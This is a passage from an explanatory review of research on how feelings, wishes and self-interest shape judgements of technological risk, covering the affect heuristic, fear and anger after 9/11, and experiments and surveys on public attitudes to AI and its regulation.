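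The average correlation was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. The correlations were −0.71 and 0.07 for alcohol, and −0.30 and −0.07 for nuclear power. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, although the difference was statistically significant for only five.

The original puzzle was about how one person rates many things. Within each student's own ratings, the average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the experiment gives modest support to the idea that people rely more on feelings when they are hurried. It also suggests that extra time does not remove the pattern.

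### Telling people about one side only

The second experiment by Finucane and colleagues was a more direct test. They gave American students a short text about either the risk or the benefit of a technology and measured how the students' view of the other changed. There were four kinds of text, describing high benefit, low benefit, high risk or low risk. The high-benefit text about nuclear power, for example, described it as independent of oil from distant countries and able to meet growing demand for electricity. Each student read the same kind of text about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, and rated all three technologies on ten-point scales before and after reading.

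Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text had not mentioned any benefits. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, changes in the rating that the text addressed correlated at −0.75 with changes in the other rating.

That correlation overstates how consistent the effect was, because it comes from twelve group results, in which most of the differences between individuals have cancelled out. The texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating went in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent and went the opposite way 23 percent. The affect heuristic describes a tendency across a group, and many individuals in the experiment did not show it.

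Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half American and half British. They registered their plans in advance and excluded participants who guessed the hypothesis. The correlation across the twelve combinations was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The average changes on the ten-point scales, across all three technologies, show the size of the effect better.

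| What the text said | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, with shifts of about half a point to a point. The fourth failed because people who read that a technology had little use did not come to think it was more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about benefits may produce weaker feelings than news about risks, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, because nobody would keep using them.

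The replication shows that information about a technology's risks changes how people judge its benefits, and vice versa. Efendic and colleagues point out that feelings may not be the cause, because neither experiment showed that the texts worked by changing how people felt. People may instead take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The wording of the questions is another possible explanation. The American participants rated how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole", and someone who had just read about nuclear accidents could reasonably subtract that harm from the benefits of nuclear power.

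Attempts to observe feelings directly have given mixed results. Earlier researchers found that putting people in a bad mood strengthened the negative relation between judged risk and benefit. Efendić and colleagues measured people's moods without trying to change them and found a slightly stronger relation among those in more pleasant moods, though few of their participants felt bad. In a separate experiment with 143 people, summarised by Newswise, Efendić compared feelings with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall was more strongly connected with judged risk, but recalling examples also changed how people felt. A vivid news report about an AI system's failure could therefore influence people in both ways at once, and an experimenter would struggle to separate the two effects.

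Whatever the mechanism, a company that advertises that its AI may help cure diseases could make people think the product is safer without mentioning safety. A campaigner who describes only the dangers could make the same product seem less useful. Both may be telling the truth and still change the audience's opinion on a point for which they have offered no evidence.

### Fear and anger

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on judged risk, because each emotion comes with its own view of events. Frightened people feel uncertain and controlled by circumstances, while angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. People generally see less risk in what they think they understand and control. The simplest version of the affect heuristic, which treats feelings only as good or bad, implies instead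 that fear and anger should raise judged risk equally, since both feel bad.

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, reported laboratory studies whose results matched the prediction. Fearful people were pessimistic about risks and avoided gambles, while angry people were optimistic and took gambles. Angry people's risk estimates were closer to those of happy people than fearful people.

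The attacks of 11 September 2001 let Lerner and a different group of colleagues test this outside the laboratory. One of the researchers, quoted in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008), explains that laboratory participants had lacked strong feelings about the subject, whereas Americans in late 2001 had strong feelings and a lot of information. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, the team first questioned people nine days after the attacks. Eight weeks later, it showed half of them real news coverage that tended to cause fear and the other half coverage that tended to cause anger.

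People who saw the frightening coverage gave higher estimates of the risk from terrorism and planned more precautions than those who saw the coverage that caused anger. The emotions people already had followed the same pattern. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 percent of that gap. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that fearful participants leaned towards conciliation and angry ones towards deportation.

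Participants were randomly assigned to the coverage they saw, so at least one group must have misjudged the threat. The clips might have differed in the information they contained as well as the emotions they aroused, which would explain part of the gap between the groups' estimates. No group watched a neutral clip, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from fear raising the estimates and how much from anger lowering them.

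The accuracy of participants' estimates is easier to judge in this study than in most others like it. On average, participants put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the coming year at 20 percent, and the average American's at 48 percent. In a representative sample, these figures should match, because the participants' average risk is the same as the average American's. Both figures were also far too high, since even the lower one would have required attacks to directly affect one in five Americans within a year.

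Angry people therefore estimated the risk of terrorism more accurately than frightened people did, but only because anger happened to lower estimates that were too high. Anger would make an estimate less accurate if the estimate were already too low. A year after the experiment, people's emotional reactions still predicted how much risk they saw. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that people who let themselves become angry may overestimate the chance that anti-terror programmes will succeed.

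Anger also differs from sadness in how it affects people's explanations of events. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that people primed to feel angry gave more causes for the attacks than people primed to feel sad.

Emotion and policy preference are less closely linked than the contrast between conciliation and deportation suggests. *Angry at the Unjust, Scared of the Powerful* reports two later experiments on terrorist threats, in which describing an enemy as more unjust made participants angrier and describing it as more powerful made them more afraid. Anger was a main source of support for both attack and defence, and fear also predicted support for both. But participants favoured negotiation more when they were afraid and less when they were angry. Both reactions could be sensible, since an enemy's power is a good reason to negotiate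 with it whatever one feels.

This means that "negative feelings" about AI are a poor guide to what people believe about it. Surveys have linked such feelings to support for regulation, but a writer angry that a company used her books without permission may want very different rules from a parent afraid of what a chatbot might tell his son. If the terrorism results also apply to AI, the writer could even think AI less dangerous than the parent does while being just as hostile to it.

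### The same facts about nanotechnology

If feelings guide judgements of risk, it matters where people get their feelings about a technology they have barely heard of. In the 2000s, few Americans said they were familiar with nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles and structures. Polls found that those who said they were tended to favour it, and some commentators concluded that support would grow as the public learned more.

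Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, tested that conclusion on more than 1,800 Americans. They first measured each person's cultural outlook on two scales, one from a preference for social hierarchy to a preference for equality, and the other from individualism to a preference for collective responsibility. One randomly chosen group then read only a description of nanotechnology, while another also read a short paragraph on its possible benefits and another on its possible risks.

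People with opposite outlooks hardly differed in how they weighed the risks against the benefits if they had read only the description, but they disagreed sharply if they had read the balanced paragraphs. Among these readers, most who favoured hierarchy and individualism thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most who favoured equality and collective responsibility thought the opposite. Learning more did not make people more favourable overall, so the polls' results probably arose because people who already liked new technology were the ones who read about it.

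Kahan and colleagues argue that people credit whichever information fits their way of life. For example, someone who admires private enterprise is less willing to believe that its products need restricting than someone who distrusts it. This would be motivated reasoning, with feelings as one way that values affect how people interpret facts.

The experiment is open to the objection from Bayes' rule because the two camps, though they started with similar opinions of nanotechnology, had different opinions of industry, regulators and earlier technologies. A person who believes that companies have often hidden the dangers of new chemicals has some reason to give more weight to the paragraph about risks. Even so, the result shows that balanced information can split a public without firm opinions into two opposed camps, which is a reason to doubt that neutral explanation will settle arguments about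 AI.

### Wanting something to be true

Desirability bias starts from a wish about what will happen, not from a feeling about the technology itself. The experimental evidence that people believe what they want to believe is surprisingly limited, given how familiar the idea is. Supporters of a political candidate are more likely than opponents to expect a victory, but they also spend their time with other supporters, which gives them a misleading sample. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to change how much people want an outcome without changing their evidence. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the studies that did so.

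Many of those studies used a card game. Participants learn how many cards in a small pack are marked, then predict whether the next card drawn will be marked. In some rounds they win something if a marked card is drawn, and in others they lose something. The prediction does not affect the draw, yet people predict a marked card more often when they would gain from it. Krizan and Windschitl found this effect to be reliable, but it largely disappeared when experimenters asked how probable a marked card was instead of asking for a yes or a no. Beyond games of this kind, Krizan and Windschitl found few well-controlled experiments and little consistent evidence of the bias.

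People's hopes can change what they predict without changing what they believe. If a player has to predict whether a card drawn from a pack of ten will be marked, and she knows that five are, both answers are equally likely to be right, so she may as well give the one she hopes for. If she is then asked for the probability, she will say 50 percent.

These results seem to conflict with the lawsuit experiments, in which plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants even though both could earn money for accuracy. This may be because the lawsuit evidence was more ambiguous. Students could stress or pass over many points in 27 pages of testimony, whereas someone who can count the marked cards has nothing to interpret, and Kunda's theory predicts more bias when evidence is open to interpretation. But the lawsuit students also had a side to argue, and the experiments on advocates suggest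 that this is enough to bias people even without any financial gain. Researchers therefore have good evidence that people are biased when they have a side to argue and the evidence is ambiguous, but much weaker evidence that wanting an outcome is enough to bias them.

So we shouldn't assume that optimists about AI, or pessimists who would welcome a ban, believe what they do because they want it to be true. We need surveys to find out whether forecasts of AI's progress follow the forecasters' wishes. The card games suggest that people answering these surveys will be more likely to state a hope or a fear if asked yes or no whether AI will cause a disaster than if asked how probable a disaster is.

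### Feelings as information

Many psychologists who study emotion think it can help judgement as well as hinder it. Finucane and colleagues drew on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who holds that people learn over a lifetime to attach good and bad feelings to the images in their minds, so the thought of a dangerous act feels bad before they have calculated anything. As evidence he pointed to patients with certain kinds of brain damage, who lack these emotional signals and make worse decisions. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) describes two ways of dealing with risk, a fast one through feelings and a slow one through analysis.

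Feelings can also reflect what a person values. When she compares *p* × *H* with *C*, her dread may help her recognise that the harm, *H*, is especially bad. Two technologies might each be expected to kill a hundred people a year, one through accidents to adults who chose to use it and the other through a rare disaster that would strike a whole town. Someone who dreads the second more may have counted the deaths correctly but also care about consent or the survival of communities, which expected deaths don't measure.

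This defence does not cover a feeling that changes *p*, the probability of the harm. Such a change is justified only if the feeling came from experience of similar dangers. An engineer who has spent years with a type of machine may be right to feel uneasy before she can say why, because her past mistakes have trained the feeling. Hardly anyone has such experience of advanced AI, and people's feelings about it may come from films or advertisements. Fischhoff, who thinks that emotions can both support and confound thought, notes that people struggle to make decisions about events they have never experienced, partly because they don't know what they would want.

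Feelings also respond poorly to numbers. Sax and Doran (2024), in *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk*, describe what psychologists call numbing, in which one person's death may move us but we hardly feel the difference between 500 deaths and 600. Numbing makes people underrate very large disasters, so emotion does not always exaggerate danger, and a calm response to a possible catastrophe may come from emotion as much as a panicked one does.

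Sax and Doran quote Slovic's view that the affect heuristic "works beautifully under some circumstances and fails miserably in others", and that the law must learn to tell the difference. They looked for failures in a subset of the roughly 130,000 public comments that the American drug regulator received in 2021 before it authorised a Covid vaccine for children aged 5 to 11. Most of the comments opposed authorisation, and opposition was associated with statements that misjudged the risks. People who write to a regulator are not typical of the public, and their comments can't show whether fear caused their beliefs or resulted from them. But Sax and Doran could identify mistaken statements by comparing them with an evidence-based assessment of the vaccine's risks. There is no agreed estimate of the long-term dangers of AI, so a regulator reading letters about them can't easily tell a misplaced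 fear from a well-founded one.

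## Experiments on how people judge AI and its regulation

Nobody can yet check long-term forecasts about AI against what happened, but researchers can test whether people correctly read a few figures about an AI system. They can also tell randomly chosen people something new about AI and compare their opinions with those of people who did not hear it. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, almost all with members of the public.

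### Tables comparing people with AI

In the American experiment on gun control, people tended to misread a table of results when the correct answer went against their politics. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, adapted this test to AI in two online experiments with German adults, and registered their plans in advance. The first experiment was about residents' parking permits. Its 1,692 participants read that a study had asked recent applicants whether they were satisfied with how the town had processed their application. Some participants saw this table.

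| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 |

They then had to choose whether the clerks or the AI had the better rating. More people were satisfied with the clerks, but the clerks had also processed more applications. Of the 446 people whose applications went to clerks, 348 (78 percent) were satisfied, compared with 202 of the 243 (83 percent) whose applications went to the AI. The AI therefore had the better rating.

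Another version swapped the figures so that the clerks did better. Two more versions used the same figures but labelled the rows "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Each participant saw one of the four versions at random. Participants had no reason to favour either municipality, so if attitudes to AI distort how people read the figures, those attitudes should predict the answers only when the labels mention AI.

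Participants had already rated their agreement with statements about AI, such as that it is exciting or sinister. Hemesath and Tepe used these ratings to calculate how welcome the correct answer would be to each person. Enthusiasts would welcome a table showing that the AI did better than the clerks, and sceptics would welcome the opposite result.

With neutral labels, people's attitudes to AI made no difference to whether they chose the correct answer. Compared with people who saw neutral labels, those who saw the AI labels were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer if they would strongly welcome it, and more than 20 points less likely if they would strongly dislike it. The calculation pools enthusiasts with sceptics, so it does not show whether one group misreads figures more than the other.

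The second experiment had 2,464 participants and covered two more serious uses of AI. One table showed how many test drives of conventional and self-driving cars involved a life-threatening technical failure. The other compared how well psychiatrists and an AI program predicted whether prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release. Hemesath and Tepe also tested whether people misread the tables to suit their views on regulation, which were measured by how far participants agreed that the government should regulate AI more strictly.

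| Use of AI | Effect of attitudes to AI | Effect of views on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | Strong, for welcome and unwelcome answers | No clear effect |
| Self-driving cars | About as strong as for parking permits | Weak and uncertain |
| Predicting reoffending | Strong, but only for unwelcome answers | Up to 15 points fewer correct answers, but only for unwelcome ones |

In a statistical model that combined all three uses, the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The gap between reoffending and the other two may therefore not need an explanation, such as people's strong views on crime and punishment.

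The weak results for views on regulation may also come from poor measurement. Hemesath and Tepe wrote several statements to measure these views, but people's answers to them were barely related, so the main analysis used only one. The effects were clearly larger when they instead used the statement that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people's general attitudes to AI affect how they read figures about it, but does not establish how much their views on regulation do.

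Participants also found the tables hard. Only 52 percent of answers about parking permits were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. For cars and reoffending, 66 percent and 61 percent were correct. Some participants probably never compared the percentages and gave the answer that fitted their opinion of AI, much as people in the card games predicted the card they hoped for when both answers were equally likely. Guessing in line with one's opinion is a smaller error than working out the right answer and then persuading oneself that it is wrong, but researchers can't distinguish the two from these results.

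### Wishes or expectations

Hemesath and Tepe call their result motivated reasoning, but their attitude questionnaire covers beliefs as well as feelings. One item is that AI is sinister, which expresses a feeling. Another is that AI systems make many errors, a belief someone may hold because a chatbot has often given her wrong answers.

A sceptic who expects AI to make errors may accept the parking table's misleading first impression, that the clerks did better, because she expected it rather than because she wants it to be true. Tappin and colleagues' objection therefore applies here too. The neutral labels don't resolve it, because they remove people's expectations along with their wishes.

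The sceptic has still made a mistake, because she was asked which did better according to the table, and her prior beliefs don't change that answer. The cars are a less clear case. In one version, conventional cars had a life-threatening failure in 75 of 298 test drives, about a quarter. A reader who knows how rarely ordinary cars fail this way could reasonably suspect a flaw in the study.

Hemesath and Tepe suggest repeating the test with tables that come from an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. This would show whether people take the source into account, but an unbiased reader would also trust a partisan source less. Little and Nunnari describe a method that would better separate wishes from expectations. In it, people hear that the true figure is above or below their own middle guess. No researcher appears to have tried this method with AI.

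People sometimes accept unwelcome information about AI. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired about 1,500 American online workers to rate the tone of eight expert comments. Some workers got mostly favourable comments about AI, some got mostly critical ones and the rest got comments about fashion. Several days later, in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer, the workers said whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as who gets food stamps or parole.

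Initially sceptical workers became more supportive after reading favourable comments, and initially supportive workers became less so after reading critical ones. The average changes were modest and varied by subject. Favourable comments raised support by 12 percentage points for letting algorithms decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, but hardly changed opinions on parole.

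This result may not contradict the German ones, because the tasks were very different. The German tables were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, while workers could understand an expert's comment without doing any arithmetic. A change in the right direction also doesn't prove that wishes had no influence. Some workers may have changed their views less than the comments justified, and the experiment had no standard for how much they should have changed them.

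Margalit and Raviv began the experiment in February 2023, when ChatGPT was new and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on these questions. Margalit called the chance to build a cross-party coalition "perhaps only a temporary one". PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, from July 2026, reports that a person's party now tends to predict their position on regulating technology. The experiment's results depended on participants having little reason to defend a party's position, so Americans may since have become less willing to accept unwelcome information about AI.

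### News about jobs

Workers who fear for their jobs have a personal stake in AI policy. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) tested whether telling people how technology would affect jobs changes their views on regulation. They told some participants about the effects on people who do routine, repetitive work, and others about the effects on white-collar workers who do mainly mental work. A placebo group got neither message.

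Heinrich and Witko expected both messages to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job the message described. An increase among everyone would suggest sociotropic concern, since people would be responding to other workers' problems, while an extra increase among the workers described would suggest self-interest.

On average, the messages had only a modest effect, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the messages about AI, in the way Heinrich and Witko had expected. They may have better understood what the news meant for their work. But Heinrich and Witko could not randomly assign familiarity with technology, and people who have it may also differ in income, education or type of job, any of which could explain their stronger response. A result for one group is also more likely to be a fluke than a result for the whole sample.

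Even if the result holds, it is not evidence of bias. An accountant who learns that AI may replace her has less to lose from regulation (a lower *C*), so she can favour it without exaggerating any danger. To detect motivated reasoning, researchers would also have to ask whether she now thought AI more likely to cause harms unrelated to her job, such as accidents or fraud. If she did, self-interest might have distorted her estimate, although news of AI's progress could also be a sound reason to expect more accidents.

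Other experiments suggest that concern for society affects the public's views more than self-interest does. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans for *The End of Work Feels Near*. Most respondents saw automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were worried about their own prospects. These answers are compatible, because even a large rise in unemployment would leave most people in work. Participants randomly chosen to receive scientific findings on the likely effects of automation became less concerned, though their response depended on what they had believed before.

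In an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly assigned some participants to use generative AI, which produces text or images. Those who used it did not come to see their own jobs as more at risk, and they thought better of the technology than those who did not. Yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that concern for society outweighed self-interest. In *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, a conference paper on two linked experiments, Heinrich, Archer and Witko similarly argue that people's views on policy are shaped by what happens to workers rather than to firms.

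We can learn little from these experiments about people with a large stake in AI. Most participants owned no AI shares and had no campaign to fund, and their survey answers could not protect their jobs.

### Parents who buy a tool they would ban

People's behaviour can also seem to contradict their beliefs. A mother who learns that a product may harm her child and buys it anyway seems to have ignored the evidence. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) report such a pattern but explain it differently.

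In their first experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers named the highest price they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child's schoolwork. The $60 subscription was to a general-purpose AI model without safeguards against students relying on it too much. The researchers drew a random sum, and parents whose price was above it got the subscription while the others got the money. Under these rules, a parent does best by naming what the subscription is worth to her. Each parent named a price for each of four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in the state used AI.

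All the parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they use it. A randomly chosen half also learned about a trial in which high-school students used AI for a semester. When those students later took a test without it, their quantitative reasoning scores were nearly 20 percent lower.

At the start, both groups of parents believed on average that AI improved students' skills. Reading about the trial led one group to believe on average that AI harmed those skills, and the two groups' average beliefs then differed by 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Yet the parents who had read about the trial were willing to pay practically the same for the subscription as the others. They were also more likely to prefer that no student was allowed to use AI tools (57 percent, compared with 44 percent of the others).

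Other teenagers' use of AI had a much larger effect on the price. Parents would pay over 60 percent more if 80 percent of other teenagers used AI than if 20 percent did, a difference of about $11. When Bursztyn and colleagues gave each parent in a new sample only one of these situations, the average price was $26.02 at 80 percent and $17.98 at 20 percent, so the increase did not come only from parents comparing the two.

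Bursztyn and colleagues explain these results as a rat race. Suppose a student gains 4 units of advantage if she uses AI when her classmates don't, and falls behind by 6 if she goes without it when they all use it. Suppose also that a parent believes AI does 3 units of long-term harm to any student who uses it.

| | Classmates don't use AI | Classmates use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Her child uses AI | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
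| Her child doesn't | 0 | −6 |

Her child is better off using AI whatever the classmates do, by 1 unit in the first case and 3 in the second. If every parent reasons this way, every child ends up at −3, whereas a ban would leave them all at 0. Economists call this a collective-action problem, because the choice that is best for each person leaves everyone worse off when all of them make it. The parent can therefore fully believe the evidence, buy the subscription and vote for the ban without contradicting herself.

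The example also shows why bad news about the tool would raise support for a ban. If the parent had thought the harm was only 1 unit, a ban would have improved her child's position by 1 unit, from −1 to 0. Once she believes the harm is 3 units, a ban is worth 3 units to her.

But the news should also have lowered the subscription's value to her, from 5 units to 3 when all the classmates use AI, so she should still buy it but at a lower price. Parents in the first experiment hardly lowered their price. They may have cared much more about their child's next few exams than about her skills years later. Concern about those skills could then have been strong enough to decide their answer to a yes-or-no question about a ban, under which no child would fall behind, but too weak to change their price much. A later experiment is consistent with this explanation. Bursztyn and colleagues added a summary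 of a policy report warning that AI's risks in education may outweigh its benefits. Parents who read this stronger evidence lowered their average price, though they still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

Some bias may remain because the researchers measured beliefs by asking parents to estimate results from trials on other people's children. A parent could accept that those students lost skills while assuming that her own child would use the tool wisely. However, 78 percent of parents agreed that AI tools would help their child now but that they worried about the long-term impact. The experiment also can't show whether parents who put the next exams first are short-sighted or are right that those exams matter more.

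Bursztyn and colleagues tested another explanation, that parents take other families' use of AI as a sign that it works well. Hearing that more teenagers used it should then have improved parents' opinion of its quality and reduced their support for a ban, but it did neither. When the researchers asked parents why they supported a ban but let their own child use AI, about a fifth said that the child might fall behind, which was the most common kind of answer.

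Support for a ban also depended on the product. In a smaller experiment with 202 parents, 56 percent would ban a program that solves maths problems for students, but only 39 percent would ban a tutoring program that guides them through the work. Parents would pay more for either program if more teenagers used it. They seem to have judged each program by how likely it was to replace a student's own thinking, even though they felt similar pressure to buy both.

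Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that companies and countries face similar pressure to adopt AI quickly even as they worry about its long-term risks. Their experiments did not test this, but if they are right, it is harder to infer people's beliefs from their conduct. A chief executive who builds AI while calling for limits that would bind every company may be insincere, or she may believe that if her company stopped alone, it would fall behind without reducing the danger.

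### Inducing emotions and assigning stakes

To find out whether emotions affect people's views on AI policy, an experimenter would have to change how people feel without changing what they know. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave some of their 2,142 American participants good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. The good news was mostly about saving energy in buildings, and the bad news about how much electricity AI uses.

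Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (harmful) to 100 (beneficial). Compared with people who got no news, the good news raised this rating by about 21 points and the bad news lowered it by about 29. On a scale of the same length, the bad news raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points, and the good news lowered it by 4, which was not statistically significant. Support for regulation may have changed less than beliefs because most people already favoured it.

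The bad news also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points. The affect heuristic predicts this, since a person who comes to dislike AI for one reason should think worse of it in other ways. But people might also reasonably count environmental damage as harm to humanity. And the good news did not improve expectations for humanity, possibly because it concerned a narrower use of AI. Brodeur and colleagues varied information rather than emotion, so their results can't separate the effect of emotion from that of reasoning.

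A student experiment with 1,200 Americans came closer to varying emotion. It compared a control group with people who read a frightening article about AI catastrophes, a hopeful one or a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised perceived risk most, but the hopeful one raised support for a federal regulator at least as much as the frightening one did, apparently because it made people think regulation could work. The articles differed in content as well as tone, so fear and hope may not have been the only causes.

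Researchers have tested the effect of emotion more directly on views about other policies. Marginal Revolution's *Emotions and Policy Views* (2025) gives the abstract of a study that used videos to induce emotions in Americans and then asked about policy. Negative emotions raised support for trade protection, immigration restrictions, redistribution and climate policies, and anger had a much stronger effect than fear. Positive emotions had little effect. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have induced fear or hope in this way and then measured views on AI policy. The results for trade and immigration are a poor guide to those views, because a frightened person could want stricter rules on AI or want her country to build it before a rival does.

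No researcher appears to have given people a financial stake in AI and then measured their views on regulating it. Jha and Shayo's experiment in Israel, in which randomly chosen voters received financial assets before an election, could serve as a model. An experimenter could give some participants shares in AI companies and others shares in unrelated companies, then ask both groups some months later how likely AI is to cause specific harms and how strictly the government should regulate it. Asking about harms and regulation separately would show whether the shares had changed people's beliefs about the risks or only their preferences about regulation.

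The closest test so far is part of Margalit and Raviv's field experiment. Workers could apply for a task that paid $3 instead of $1. Some were told that an algorithm had judged them unsuitable, and others that a member of staff had. Workers whom the algorithm assigned to a task, at either pay rate, were less satisfied and put in less effort. But losing $2 because of an algorithm did not make people less willing to let algorithms make decisions for the government. The loss was tiny and the workers had nothing to gain from stricter rules, so the result is weak evidence about people whose salaries depend on how governments regulate AI.

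## Surveys of the public, experts and officials

Many people already have a financial stake in AI. Surveys can reach engineers at AI companies, workers who may lose their jobs to AI and officials who may have to write the rules. Researchers can compare their views with those of people who have less to gain or lose, and the views of people who fear AI with those of people who don't.

These comparisons are harder to interpret than an experiment because researchers didn't randomly assign people's stakes or feelings. If translators support AI regulation more than plumbers do, for example, they may be exaggerating AI's dangers or simply protecting their pay. They may also know more about AI's mistakes because they correct them at work, or people who become translators may already have distrusted technology companies. Finding the same views in both groups would be more informative, since self-interest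 would then probably have little effect.

### Workers who may lose their jobs

Political scientists studied how self-interest affects opinions about policy long before AI became a political subject. Sears and Funk (1991), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes*, reviewed this research and concluded that people's material stakes usually predict their views only weakly. For instance, white Americans whose children might be bused to another school for racial integration were hardly more opposed to busing than other white Americans. The main exceptions were policies with large and obvious costs or benefits, such as property tax cuts for homeowners. Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001), in *When Self-Interest Matters*, found that people relied more on self-interest when they had a clear stake in a policy and were prompted to think about it.

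These findings suggest that self-interest should have little effect on most people's views about AI regulation, because hardly anyone knows how a particular rule would change their pay. It could have a much larger effect on the views of a company founder, who can work out what a three-month delay would cost her.

Vesely and Kim (2024), in *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, looked for such an effect in a September 2023 survey of 2,864 people in Germany and Spain. More than 60 percent in each country supported "much stricter" oversight of the safety of commercial AI research. Respondents also estimated what share of workers in their occupation AI would replace within ten years, and those who expected more job losses supported oversight slightly less. In Germany, support was 0.11 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in expected job losses.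 In Spain it was 0.07 lower, which was only marginally significant. People's expectations about AI's effect on their own economic well-being did not predict their support in either country.

Vesely and Kim say this seems to count against motivated reasoning, because they would expect workers who feared for their jobs to demand rules that slow AI down. But workers could demand such rules out of plain self-interest, and the survey did not ask how dangerous people thought AI was. The result is better evidence that fear of losing work does not increase support for every kind of AI regulation.

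Vesely and Kim suggest two possible reasons why the relation went in the opposite direction. People may think that safety rules would make businesses trust AI more and adopt it sooner, or they may want laws that deal with unemployment directly and see safety rules as a distraction. Another possibility is that people who expect AI to replace their colleagues are impressed by what it can do, and so worry less about its safety.

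Concern for others did predict support for oversight, which was higher among people who described themselves as willing to share without expecting anything in return, by 0.13 standard deviations in Spain and 0.11 in Germany. This fits the experiments in which concern for society affected people's views on automation more than concern for their own jobs did. All these relationships are weak, though. Everything the researchers measured, including age and attitudes to risk, together explained only 10 to 13 percent of the variation in support.

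A larger survey also found no sign that workers' views follow their occupations. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 on a seven-point scale and did not differ significantly between occupations. Lundgren and Tallberg infer that people in all kinds of work share the worry about jobs. However, their occupational categories were so broad that the survey could easily have missed an effect among the most exposed workers. For example, a translator and a surgeon could both count as professionals, although AI threatens their incomes to very different degrees.

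### People who expect AI to harm them

A personal stake seems to matter more when researchers simply ask people whether AI will harm them. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI or to promote innovation, let either governments or technology firms develop the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer varied these features at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

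Proposals aimed at safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. This preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them badly, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data.

People's answers about personal harm may reflect their general opinion of AI rather than self-interest. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about personal harm separately for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and found the same pattern each time. An accountant can probably say something specific about how AI at work will affect her, but she is much less likely to know how military AI will. Her answer about warfare therefore probably depends on what she thinks of the technology. If her answer about work does too, the survey mostly shows that people who think badly of AI want protection from it.

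*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a US survey of 1,099 adults, conducted between May and July 2023. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI may harm them personally, harm people in the United States, harm future generations and cause human extinction. Those who expected AI to harm them usually expected it to harm others too, and the four answers were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into a single measure of perceived risk.

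Survey respondents agreed more strongly that AI may harm future generations (5.07 out of 7 on average) than that it may harm them personally (4.39). Much of the public's worry about AI is therefore concern for society, and a researcher who asks only about personal harm could mistake it for self-interest.

These results have the same difficulty as the older research. Occupation is a fairly objective measure of a person's stake in AI, but it predicts little about their opinions. Expected harm predicts more, but it is partly an opinion about AI, so it isn't independent evidence of what shaped people's other opinions.

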